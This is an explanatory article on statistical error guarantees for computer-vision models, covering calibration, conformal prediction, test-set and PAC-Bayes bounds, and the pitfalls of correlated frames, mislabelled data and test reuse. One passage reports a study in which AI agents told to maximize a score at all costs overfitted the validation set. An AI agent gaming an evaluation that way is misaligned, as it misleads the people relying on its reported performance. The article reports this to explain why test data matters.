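# Guaranteed error bounds for machine learning models, and why images make them hard

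## What it means to guarantee a vision model's error

A guaranteed error bound is a limit on how often, or how badly, a machine learning model will err, with a proof that the limit holds under listed assumptions and with a stated probability. Few vision models (which classify photographs, find objects in them or trace outlines) come with one. Their developers usually publish a benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of labelled test images that the model got right, and the model gives a confidence score with each answer.

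A vision model's test accuracy measures how often it was right on the test images. Alone, it doesn't show how much the accuracy could differ on other images from the same source, and it may be no guide at all to images from a different source. It also doesn't show which individual answers are doubtful. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) observe in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* that developers who follow the standard routine of training, validation and test data tend to stop at the overall figure, so failures on individual inputs often go unnoticed.

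A classifier's confidence score is not a reliable measure of how likely its answer is to be right. Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers adding up to one, and users read the largest number as the probability that the answer is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct. The networks of 2017 were mostly overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found the newer image models well calibrated, vision transformers especially. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then tested a later generation on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, and found those models underconfident. One of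 them, ConvNeXt, got 86.2% of the images right but had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer with 81.8% accuracy.

So the direction of the fault has reversed within a decade, and nobody can assume which way it will go in the next model. Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reason in text, have a further problem. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a model can correct itself several times, reach a wrong answer and still state high confidence, because its stated confidence depends little on its reasoning. The usual calibration metrics do not detect this.

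### Four guarantees for one camera

A factory might use a camera above a conveyor belt to photograph each metal part. A trained classifier assigns the part to one of five bins: sound, scratched, dented, cracked or misshapen. A second model marks the damaged pixels for the repair station.

**A bound on the average error rate.** The error rate, or risk, is the average loss of a fixed model over the distribution of images it will meet. If a wrong bin costs 1 and a right one 0, the risk is the share of parts in the wrong bin. Nobody can observe it directly, since most of those parts do not exist yet, but anyone with n labelled photographs that played no role in training can bound it. The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Bates and colleagues use as their warm-up case:

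risk ≤ observed error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is the tolerated chance that a misleading sample makes the bound false. If the classifier makes 40 errors on 2,000 test parts, the observed error rate is 2.0%. The margin at δ = 0.05 is 2.7 percentage points, so the bound is 4.7%. The proof requires the photographs to be independent draws from one fixed distribution (i.i.d.), as when an inspector picks each test part at random from a production process that never changes, rather than taking 2,000 consecutive parts from one morning.

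**A set that contains the true answer.** Instead of one bin, the system can return a prediction set, a set of answers built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. A part with an ambiguous dark line might get "scratched or cracked". That probability is called the coverage, and α (alpha) is the tolerated rate of misses, so α = 0.1 means 90% coverage. Conformal prediction, the standard method, gives each candidate answer a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the answer fits the image according to the model. It keeps the answers that score at or below a threshold, which it sets using the scores on a calibration set of labelled images kept out of training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the coverage holds however bad the model is. A bad model produces large sets.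 A set of all five bins always contains the truth but is useless to the factory, much like a vacuous bound, which is true but uninformative, such as an error rate of at most 100%.

Coverage requires only that the images be exchangeable, a slightly weaker condition than i.i.d. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines data as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. For example, photographs of parts drawn at random from one crate without replacement are exchangeable. Each cracked part drawn makes the next one slightly less likely to be cracked, so the draws are not independent, but every order is equally probable.

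The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over all images. Angelopoulos and Bates use two groups to show how this average can hide failures in one of them. In a factory, suppose 90% of the parts are steel and their prediction sets always contain the truth, while the other 10% are brass and their sets never do. Marginal coverage is then exactly 90%. Conditional coverage is coverage within a class, within a group or for a given image, and here it is zero for brass. In general, no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible image without further assumptions.

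The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, but a factory normally draws only one. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, the actual coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. A buyer who cannot accept 88% should ask for a guarantee that also specifies δ. In such a guarantee, α limits the share of future parts that go wrong, and δ limits the chance that an unlucky calibration draw pushes that share above α. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, if many factories each calibrated on their own sample, no more than about one in a hundred would have a miss rate above 5%. This stronger guarantee needs i.i.d. data because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, the distribution of the calibration scores must approach the true one as the sample grows, and exchangeability alone does not ensure that.

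**A limit on a task loss.** Judging the damage-marking model's masks as simply right or wrong is too coarse, because almost every mask contains some error. The factory cares about the share of damaged pixels that the mask misses. Lowering the threshold at which a pixel counts as damaged enlarges the mask and never increases that share, so a calibration procedure can choose a threshold that provably limits its average. In the version by Bates and colleagues, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration images, the average loss on future images is at most α. The loss can also weight errors by severity. In their medical illustration, missing a stroke has a loss of 100 and missing a normal scan 0.1. A factory could likewise give cracks and scratches different weights.

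*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) has a version without δ, which limits the loss averaged over calibration sets as well. In its test on images of gut polyps, the missed share averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. A guarantee on the average does not limit that spread. *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) applies the approach in a setting much like the repair station. Under either version, a mask covering the entire part misses nothing, so a limit on missed pixels is of little use without a measure of how much sound metal the masks include.

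**One kind of guarantee is that the prediction for a given photograph survives small changes to it.** *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls a classifier certifiably robust if one can easily verify that its prediction stays constant within some region around the input. The size of that region is the certified radius. The paper's method, randomized smoothing, classifies noisy copies of the photograph and takes a vote. The only randomness is in the noise, which the user draws, and the method assumes nothing about the underlying classifier or where the photograph came from. The guarantee does not establish that the prediction is correct, so a cracked part misclassified as "sound" can still have a valid certificate.

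| Guarantee | Random | Fixed | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate below a stated bound | The labelled test images | The model and δ | Test images i.i.d. from the distribution of future parts |
| Set contains the true bin | The calibration images and the new part together | The model, the nonconformity score and α | Calibration images and new part exchangeable |
| Missed damage at most α | The calibration images; without δ, the new part as well | The model, the loss, the range of thresholds, α and any δ | I.i.d. images with δ, exchangeable without; a bounded loss that never rises as the mask grows |
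| Bin unchanged within the certified radius | The sampled noise, if the method uses any | The photograph, the model and the measure of distance | The actual change stays inside the radius |

### Calibrated confidence and guarantees

A well-calibrated confidence score does not remove the need for an error guarantee. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of parts and reports a confidence of 0.98 for every one. The score is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the parts that need a second look. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the same point about a model that always returns the average outcome.

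Users may also want to know whether a model's confidence scores are calibrated. They estimate the calibration error from a finite sample by grouping predictions with similar confidence, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when scores vary continuously, such a sample cannot be used to certify a small error without assumptions about the distribution. Any upper bound that is valid for all distributions must, with probability at least 1 − δ, be at least as large as the average distance between the score and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For example, a perfectly calibrated classifier with scores spread very narrowly around 0.9 is right nine times in ten, at a distance of about 0.1, and wrong once in ten, at a distance of about 0.9, so the average distance is about 0.18. Although the classifier's true calibration error is zero, the certified bound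 cannot fall much below 0.18, however many test images are used.

Coarser scores avoid this problem. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, show that calibration without distributional assumptions is possible if one sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the observed share of correct answers in its bin. Smooth corrections such as Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two parameters, do not provide this guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound that, with 10 bins and 5,000 calibration images, limits the expected calibration error to no more than about 0.032, on average over calibration sets. This bound covers how closely the scores match the model's actual accuracy, but it does not limit how many errors the model makes on the factory floor.

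Smooth corrections often work well. In experiments by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling, a one-parameter relative of Platt scaling, cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. On the most heavily corrupted images, however, it left another model, EVA, with an error 0.034 higher than with no correction. These measurements are useful, but they describe particular datasets. A conformal prediction set can start from the same softmax scores, but its coverage does not depend on their being right, though better scores make the sets smaller. Conformal prediction uses a "calibration set" to choose the threshold for its guarantee, but having such a set is not evidence that the model's scores are calibrated.

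### What images add

None of the definitions above mentions pixels. Images nevertheless cause trouble, for several unrelated reasons.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers. No collection of photographs comes close to filling a space with that many dimensions.

Distance between pixel values is also a poor guide to meaning. The usual measure squares the change in every value, adds the squares and takes the square root. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, brightening the whole photograph by two levels out of 255, which no inspector would notice, moves it a distance of about 3.0. A hairline crack of 30 pixels, each 50 levels darker in all three colours, moves it only 1.9, even though only the crack changes the correct answer. Cohen and colleagues also recall that an adversary can usually flip a classifier's predicted label with a change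 too small for the eye to see.

A vision model's output can be as large as its input. A damage mask for the same photograph consists of 50,176 yes-or-no decisions, and a restored image has as many numbers as the original. Listing every plausible mask, as one lists plausible bins, is infeasible.

Video frames often show the same object many times. If a camera films each part for two seconds at 30 frames a second, 6,000 frames show only 100 parts. If the classifier gets either all frames of a part right or all of them wrong, the 6,000 frames provide only as much evidence as 100 independent images. The Hoeffding margin at δ = 0.05 is 1.6 percentage points for 6,000 independent images and 12.2 points for 100, so an analyst who treats every frame as independent will state a bound far tighter than the data support.

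A new lamp, a cleaned lens or a different steel supplier creates a distribution shift, a difference between the calibration images and those the model later receives. Bates and colleagues point out that the training images may come from anywhere, but the guarantee requires the calibration and future images to share a distribution.

Several of these guarantees do not depend explicitly on the size of the input, so the 150,528 numbers in an image do not explain most of the difficulty with them. The Hoeffding margin depends only on n and δ. Each photograph becomes a single 0 or 1 before the statistics begin, so 2,000 photographs give the same margin as 2,000 rows of a ten-column spreadsheet. A conformal threshold likewise depends on one score per image. Even the radius formula of Cohen and colleagues has no explicit term for dimension, although they concede that a fixed radius might seem less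 impressive on a larger image, and answer that larger images tolerate more noise. Such bounds can hold for images as well as for tables, and the source of the difficulty depends on the method. It may be repeated frames for an error rate, the size of the output for a mask, the choice of distance for a robustness certificate, and a change such as the new lamp for anything calibrated on last year's photographs.

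## Bounding the error rate from labelled test images

The bound on the average error rate is the easiest of these guarantees to produce. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) calls it the test set bound and argues that it should replace the error bars that most people report.

1. Freeze the model, including the image resizing, the confidence threshold and anything else that affects an answer.
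2. Decide what counts as an error, and fix δ and the number of test images, n.
3. Draw n images at random from the population the model will meet, leaving out any that played a part in building or choosing the model.
4. Have people label them without seeing the model's answers.
5. Count the errors, k, and compute an upper limit from k, n and δ.

The inspector must fix the number of images, n, before counting errors, because the formulas below assume a single look at the results. Adding images until the limit looks acceptable gives the inspector many chances to reach that limit by luck.

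### Three formulas

If the frozen model's true error rate is R, it gets each independent test image wrong with probability R, so the number of errors, k, follows a binomial distribution. As with the Hoeffding margin, the size of the image doesn't matter, because Langford allows any input space. The number of parameters in the network doesn't matter either.

The exact limit, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, comes from testing every candidate rate p. The analyst computes the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if p were the true rate, discards p if that probability is below δ, and reports the largest p that remains:

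U = the largest p for which Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≥ δ, summing over j = 0, …, k

The limit falls below R only if R was among the discarded rates, which happens with probability at most δ. In a spreadsheet, the limit is BETA.INV(1 − δ, k + 1, n − k).

The binary relative-entropy (kl) bound replaces the exact sum with a simpler quantity that is never smaller, e to the power −n·kl(k/n ‖ p). Here kl measures how far apart two error rates are:

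kl(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The upper limit is the largest p for which kl(k/n ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. Replacing kl(q ‖ p) with its lower bound 2(p − q)² simplifies this further to the Hoeffding bound from the factory example, k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Each simplification can only loosen the limit, so the Clopper-Pearson limit never exceeds Hoeffding's, a fact that *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) uses in a proof.

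One-sided 95% limits for 10,000 test images show how much the choice matters:

| Errors observed | Clopper-Pearson | kl | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1.22% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 0.17% | 0.20% | 1.32% |
| 500 (5%) | 5.37% | 5.55% | 6.22% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 50.83% | 51.22% | 51.22% |

With 500 errors, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 5.4% on the error rate, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 6.2%. Hoeffding's margin is 1.22 points in every row because it allows for the variance of a model that is wrong half the time, and a good model's error count varies much less.

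Clopper-Pearson is the best choice when each answer is either right or wrong. Its binomial sum does not apply to fractional losses, such as the share of damaged pixels that a mask misses. The kl bound is the better choice for those because it holds for any loss between 0 and 1. Hoeffding is still useful for planning, because one can solve it for n before seeing any data. For example, a margin of one percentage point at δ = 0.05 requires about 15,000 images.

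Langford warns against the common practice of reporting the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, which assumes that the error count follows a bell curve. That assumption fails near zero errors. For example, a classifier that labels all 50 test images correctly would get an interval of zero width.

### When the test finds no errors

With k = 0, the binomial sum has a single term, (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to δ gives an upper limit on p just under ln(1/δ)/n. Since ln 20 is about 3, the 95% limit after n images with no errors is roughly 3/n. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 images without an error (Hoeffding's inequality would require 150 million), and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Labelling 3 million images at ten seconds each would take one person about four years of working time.

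These are minimum sizes, and a good model can easily fail such a test. One error in 30,000 images raises the limit to 1.6 in 10,000, and supporting the original claim despite one error takes about 47,000 images. A model that errs once in 20,000 images, half the rate the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 30,000. Even for a model that errs once in 100,000, the chance is just 74%. The developers also can't repair the model after an error and retest it on the same images, because the new model depends on them.

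Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* that a team with very few labelled images cannot set enough aside for a test without harming the model. This is one reason to use bounds based on the training data instead.

### Frames, scans and patients

Video makes 30,000 images easy to collect. Suppose the factory records 100 clips of 300 frames, with one part per clip, and the classifier makes no mistake in any frame. Only the clips are independent draws, so the zero-failure rule applies with n = 100 and gives a limit of 2.95%. This means the classifier errs somewhere in at most about 3% of clips. Using n = 30,000 would wrongly treat the frames as independent and give a limit of 0.01% per frame.

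The same 3% is also the best available limit on the share of wrong frames, unless we know how errors are distributed within a clip. A classifier that gets every frame wrong in 2.9% of clips and every frame right in the rest has a frame error rate of 2.9%. It would pass a test of 100 random clips about one time in twenty.

Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work of 1965. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that the same number of independent observations would give. For clusters of m observations each,

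design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and the width of a confidence interval grows with the square root of the design effect. If every frame in a clip has the same outcome, ρ is 1, the design effect is 300, and 30,000 frames are worth 100. With ρ = 0.1 they are worth about 970. Long clips are expensive even when the correlation looks weak.

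The design effect describes variance, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls putting the effective sample size into a binomial bound a heuristic. A beta-binomial model, in which the error probability varies from cluster to cluster, is more principled. If a test has no failures, every frame has the same score, so the data contain no information about ρ. Counting clips instead of frames removes the need to estimate ρ. If there are some failures and the clips are equally long, the analyst can compute the share of wrong frames in each clip and use the kl bound with n equal to the number of clips.

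Well-known datasets contain far fewer independent units than images. The 6,019 validation frames of the driving dataset nuScenes come from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, so *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) computes its intervals by resampling whole scenes. In medicine the unit is usually the patient. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) used 44,636 test radiographs from 11,179 patients in the MIMIC-CXR collection, and they resampled patients, keeping each patient's images together.

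A long recording can provide very little information if its errors are correlated. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026), on estimating a vehicle's path from its sensors, gives the example of a track of 1,000 scans in which the correlation between the errors of consecutive scans is 0.99. The variance of the track's mean error is 179 times what it would be if the scans were independent, so the 1,000 scans carry about as much information as six independent ones. The 95% interval widens from ±0.06 cm to ±0.83 cm.

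*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives intervals for accuracy, the F1 score and similar metrics on tests with many clusters and a fair number of errors. The clusters must be independent, but any dependence within them is allowed. In simulations, the intervals had close to the intended coverage, while methods that ignored the clusters understated the variability. The theory is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the number of clusters grows. It also excludes metrics of exactly 0% or 100%, so it does not replace the zero-failure rule.

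### Wrong labels

All these formulas bound how often the model disagrees with the labels. That is the error rate only if the labels are right.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets. For most of the sets, five crowd workers then judged every flagged label. The paper estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average, with 0.54% in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 5.8% in ImageNet. Nobody checked the unflagged labels, so the true shares could only be higher. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, roughly twice the earlier estimate. Objects from several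 classes appeared in 33.3% of the images, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the thousand classes. The uncertainty about the labels is far larger than Hoeffding's margin, which is 0.55 percentage points for 50,000 images.

Guo (2026) reports in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that this relabelling and an earlier one, ReaL, agree for only 86% of the images on whether the original label is right. Guo also ran 66 classifiers on the set and found that 61% of the images that all of them got wrong were mislabelled. An engineer who looks through a strong model's apparent errors will therefore find that many are errors in the labels.

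How much the labels distort a score depends on the model. Volkov and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, a general multimodal model, was 72.5% accurate on the old labels and 77.6% accurate on the new ones. EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, went from 91.33% to 91.38%. Part of any gain comes from more lenient scoring, since an answer now counts as correct if it matches any object in the picture. But that can't explain why GPT-5.4 gained about a hundred times as much as EVA-02. The more likely reason is that EVA-02 had learned the habits of ImageNet's labellers.

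An error rate can still be bounded when some test labels are wrong, but the bound is looser. The true error rate differs from the rate of disagreement with the labels by at most the share of wrong labels, because only images with wrong labels can make the two rates differ. Suppose the model disagrees with the labels on 500 of 10,000 images, as before, and an expert who rechecks a random 1,000 of the labels finds 5 wrong. With a 2.5% risk of error allowed for each, the Clopper-Pearson upper limits are 5.45% for the disagreements and 1.16% for the wrong labels. Adding them gives a true error rate of at most about 6.6%, with 95% confidence.

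The images to recheck have to be chosen at random. Developers tend to recheck only the images where the model and the label disagree, and correct the score when the model was right. This removes errors wrongly counted against the model but never finds images where the model and the labeller gave the same wrong label, so the corrected error rate is biased downwards. Bounding a very low error rate also requires careful labelling, because if one label in a thousand is wrong, a perfect model would appear to make about 30 errors on the 30,000 images of the zero-failure test.

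### Images the model has already seen

The test set bound requires the developers to commit to a model without knowledge of the test images. Copies of test images in the training data break this condition, and image collections gathered from the web contain many copies.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, confirmed that 797 of ImageNet's validation images also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set. Each copy has a different label from its twin, and removing these images from the validation set raised the accuracy of the EfficientNetV2 classifier from 85.6% to 86.5%. Another 269 validation images had near-duplicates in training, such as crops or a second view of the same object, but removing those changed the accuracy by only 0.03 points. Duplicates therefore did little to inflate this score. Kisel and colleagues also found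 that 34 of the 50 validation images for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires, which makes that class closer to 17 independent images than to 50.

Pretraining can cause far more overlap between training and test images. Lotfinia and colleagues checked the published list of images used to pretrain RAD-DINO, a network that turns chest radiographs into numerical features, and found 114,625 of their 125,992 test radiographs on it. Pretraining used these images without their diagnoses, which is less harmful than training on the diagnoses too, but it still broke the independence that the bound requires. Many developers publish no such list. The safest test images are taken after the model is frozen and show no patient, part or scene that also appears in the training images.

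### Testing many models on one set

Suppose a team tries 100 models, or 100 confidence thresholds for one model, on the same 10,000 images and reports the best. Each limit has a 5% chance of being false, and the best result may be due to luck. The standard remedy is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of K events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of the K limits uses δ/K in place of δ, all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the guarantee covers whichever candidate the team picks.

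Dividing δ by the number of candidate models loosens the bound only modestly, because δ enters through a logarithm. For 500 errors in 10,000 images, the Clopper-Pearson limit rises from 5.4% for a single model to about 5.8% for the best of 100. Hoeffding's margin grows from 1.2 points to 1.9 for 100 candidates and 2.9 for a million. In the zero-failure test, a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 76,000 images for 100 candidates, instead of 30,000 for one. The same division works for groups of images. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) sorts predictions into K bins by confidence and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval at δ/K in each.

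K must cover every candidate that the team might have tested. Counting them is easy if the list is written in advance, but harder when each score influences the next model, as happens for years on public benchmarks, because the list then depends on the test data. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, make the list countable again by restricting the feedback. Their developer, an AI agent that writes and trains models, learns only whether each submission beats the best so far. Everything it knows about the test images is then a string of yes-or-no answers, and the union bound covers all the possible strings. With 5,000 images, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement, for which about 14 million strings are possible. The kl form tightens these margins by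 up to a factor of two. On all eight tasks, agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well on separate held-out data as those that saw full scores.

Ordinary reuse of a test set does less harm than the theory allows for, judging by the evidence that Bertran and colleagues review. In over a hundred Kaggle competitions, entrants could see their scores on one test set throughout, and the final scores on another showed little sign of substantial overfitting. Models that improved on the old ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets mostly improved on newly collected ones too, though all of them were less accurate on the new images. But the harm depends on how people use the test set. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation images themselves and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints.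 A supplier whose contract depends on one score has a similar incentive, so the buyer should keep the test images from the supplier.

### Using machine labels to stretch human ones

Human labels are the main cost of bounding the error rate this way, and a second model can often label images almost as well as a person. But that model's error rate is also unknown, so its labels can't simply be trusted. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) how to use such labels and still get a valid interval, without assuming anything about how good the labelling model is.

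The method takes a small sample of n images with human labels and a large sample of N images with machine labels only. For each image, let Z be 1 if the classifier is wrong according to a human, and g be 1 if it is wrong according to the machine. The estimate of the error rate is

(average of g over the N images) + (average of Z − g over the n images)

The added term measures the machine's bias on human-labelled images and corrects the large-sample estimate for it. Suppose the machine reports errors on 6.0% of 100,000 images. On 1,000 further images, humans find 50 errors and the machine reports 58, including 10 false alarms, and misses 2. The correction is −0.8 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 5.2%. Its standard error is 0.35 points, compared with 0.69 for the 1,000 human labels alone, so adding the machine labels reduces the standard error about as much as adding nearly 3,000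 human labels would.

The gain comes from how rarely the human and machine labels disagree. If the machine labels are poor, the interval can be wider than one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying g by a factor λ in both averages, so the machine labels drop out at λ = 0. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes its variance no larger than that of the human labels alone. People can also label the images on which the model is least certain, instead of a uniform sample. In some experiments in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), this saved over 80% of the labels that classical methods needed.

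*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states two requirements for the basic method. Both samples must be i.i.d. draws from the same population, so a team cannot have humans label last year's images and a model label this year's. The labelling model must also be independent of the data used for the estimate. A team that has no suitable labelling model and must train one on its few human labels can use the variant in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which uses the same labels for training and correction.

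*PERRY* (2025) points out that the usual intervals rely on the estimate being approximately normal in large samples. They therefore lack the exact finite-sample guarantee of Clopper-Pearson, and this matters most when errors are rare. If people check 1,000 images and find no error that the machine missed, the estimated correction may have no spread. Yet by the zero-failure rule the machine could still be missing errors on 0.3% of images, and adding more machine labels cannot lower that bound to 1 in 10,000.

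## Bounding the error rate from the training data

A team can't train on the labelled images it keeps for testing, so researchers have looked for ways to bound the error rate using the training images.

Training error alone can't bound the error rate on new images, because a large network can memorize its training data. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer networks to read digits from photographs of house numbers, with a penalty that pushed apart the networks' internal representations of images from the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten digits.

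The formulas for test images fail on training images because training chooses the network to fit those images. A union bound would have to cover every network that training could have produced. With 25 million weights stored at 8 bits each, there are 2 to the power of 200 million possible networks.

### From the union bound to PAC-Bayes

The union bound doesn't require equal shares of δ. Before seeing any training images, an analyst can give each possible network h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of P(h) × δ. Putting that into the kl bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every network at once,

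kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / n

so the limit also holds for whichever network the training picks. A network with a large weight pays little for having been chosen, and one with a tiny weight pays a lot.

A file format is one way to assign the weights. If no valid file is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−length in bits) add up to at most 1, so a network that fits into b bits can be given the weight 2^(−b). Then ln(1/P(h)) is b × ln 2 nats, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. This gives the compression form of the bound, in which the training error is that of the compressed network. The analyst must fix the format in advance. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses a version with a small extra term for the length of the file.

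PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea to networks with random weights. The analyst fixes a distribution P over networks, the prior, before seeing the data. Training then produces a second distribution Q, the posterior, and the system draws a fresh network from Q for every image it classifies. The cost becomes KL(Q‖P), the average under Q of ln(Q/P), which is small when Q stays close to P. The proof has four steps:

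1. For a single network fixed in advance, the average of e^(n·kl(training error ‖ true error)) over all possible training sets is at most 2√n.
2. The same limit holds after averaging over networks drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P for the training set actually drawn is then at most 2√n/δ, with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For any function f and any Q, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. Taking f = n·kl brings in Q, which may depend on the training images in any way.
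4. Because kl is convex, the kl between the two average error rates is no larger than the average kl.

Together they give

kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

If Q puts all its probability on one network, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)) and the compression form returns, apart from a small logarithmic term.

### How small the description has to be

Call the right-hand side c, the complexity cost in nats per training image. For a network with no training errors, kl(0 ‖ R) equals −ln(1 − R), so the bound is

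R ≤ 1 − e^(−c)

If a model's description takes one bit per training image (0.69 nats), the bound on its error rate is 50%. At ten bits per image, the bound is 99.9%, which is the error rate of guessing at random among ImageNet's thousand classes. Ten bits is also roughly what it takes to record which of the thousand classes an image belongs to, so a description long enough to contain every training label gives no useful guarantee.

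Ordinary networks are far above this. A network with 25 million weights at 8 bits each takes 139 million nats, or 108 for each of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images, which gives an error bound of 100% minus about 10^(−45) percent. A bound of 39% requires c to be 0.49, so the whole network would have to fit in about 114 kilobytes instead of 25 megabytes and still make no training errors.

Adding noise to the weights doesn't remove the problem. If P and Q are both bell curves with standard deviation σ for every weight, KL(Q‖P) is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Suppose training moves each of the 11.7 million weights of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, by just one σ. KL(Q‖P) is then 5.85 million nats, or 117 for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. A larger σ reduces KL(Q‖P) but makes the classifier less accurate. When Göring and colleagues added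 noise with σ = 0.01 to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell to 67%.

Images make these bounds hard to use because good image classifiers have so many weights. The problem is worse for video, because n is the number of clips rather than frames. With the factory's 100 clips, even a one-kilobyte network would take 55 nats per clip to describe.

### The first bounds below 100%

Researchers reduced the complexity penalty either by restricting training to a few directions in the space of weights and rounding the result coarsely, or by training the prior on part of the data so that the posterior stayed close to it. Important early results came from Dziugaite and Roy (2017), Zhou and colleagues (2019), Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) and Lotfi and colleagues (2022). Göring and colleagues list these groups' bounds for MNIST, a dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits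 that even small networks classify almost perfectly.

| Work | Test error | Bound | Network covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | about 2.5% | about 17% | Noisy |
| Zhou and colleagues | about 1% | about 46% | Compressed |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | about 1.4% | about 2.3% | Noisy |
| Lotfi and colleagues | about 1% | 11.6% | Compressed |

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got their bound so close to the test error by training the prior on part of the data. Results on harder images were much weaker. Lotfi and colleagues' compression bound on the error rate was 58.2% for CIFAR-10 and 94.6% for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Their best bound for ImageNet, 40.9%, also relied on a prior trained on part of the data.

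None of these bounds covers the ordinary network that a team would install. A compressed network may give different outputs from the original, so a bound on one network's error rate doesn't bound the other's unless someone measures how often their outputs differ.

### Bounds for the network in use

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) bound the error rate of a network exactly as trained. They divide the space of images into 200 regions, count the training images in each, and add to the training error a margin based on those counts. For ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer with a training error of 3.5% and a validation error of 20.3%, they report a bound of 30.0% with at least 95% confidence. All 30 ImageNet networks they tried had bounds well below 100%.

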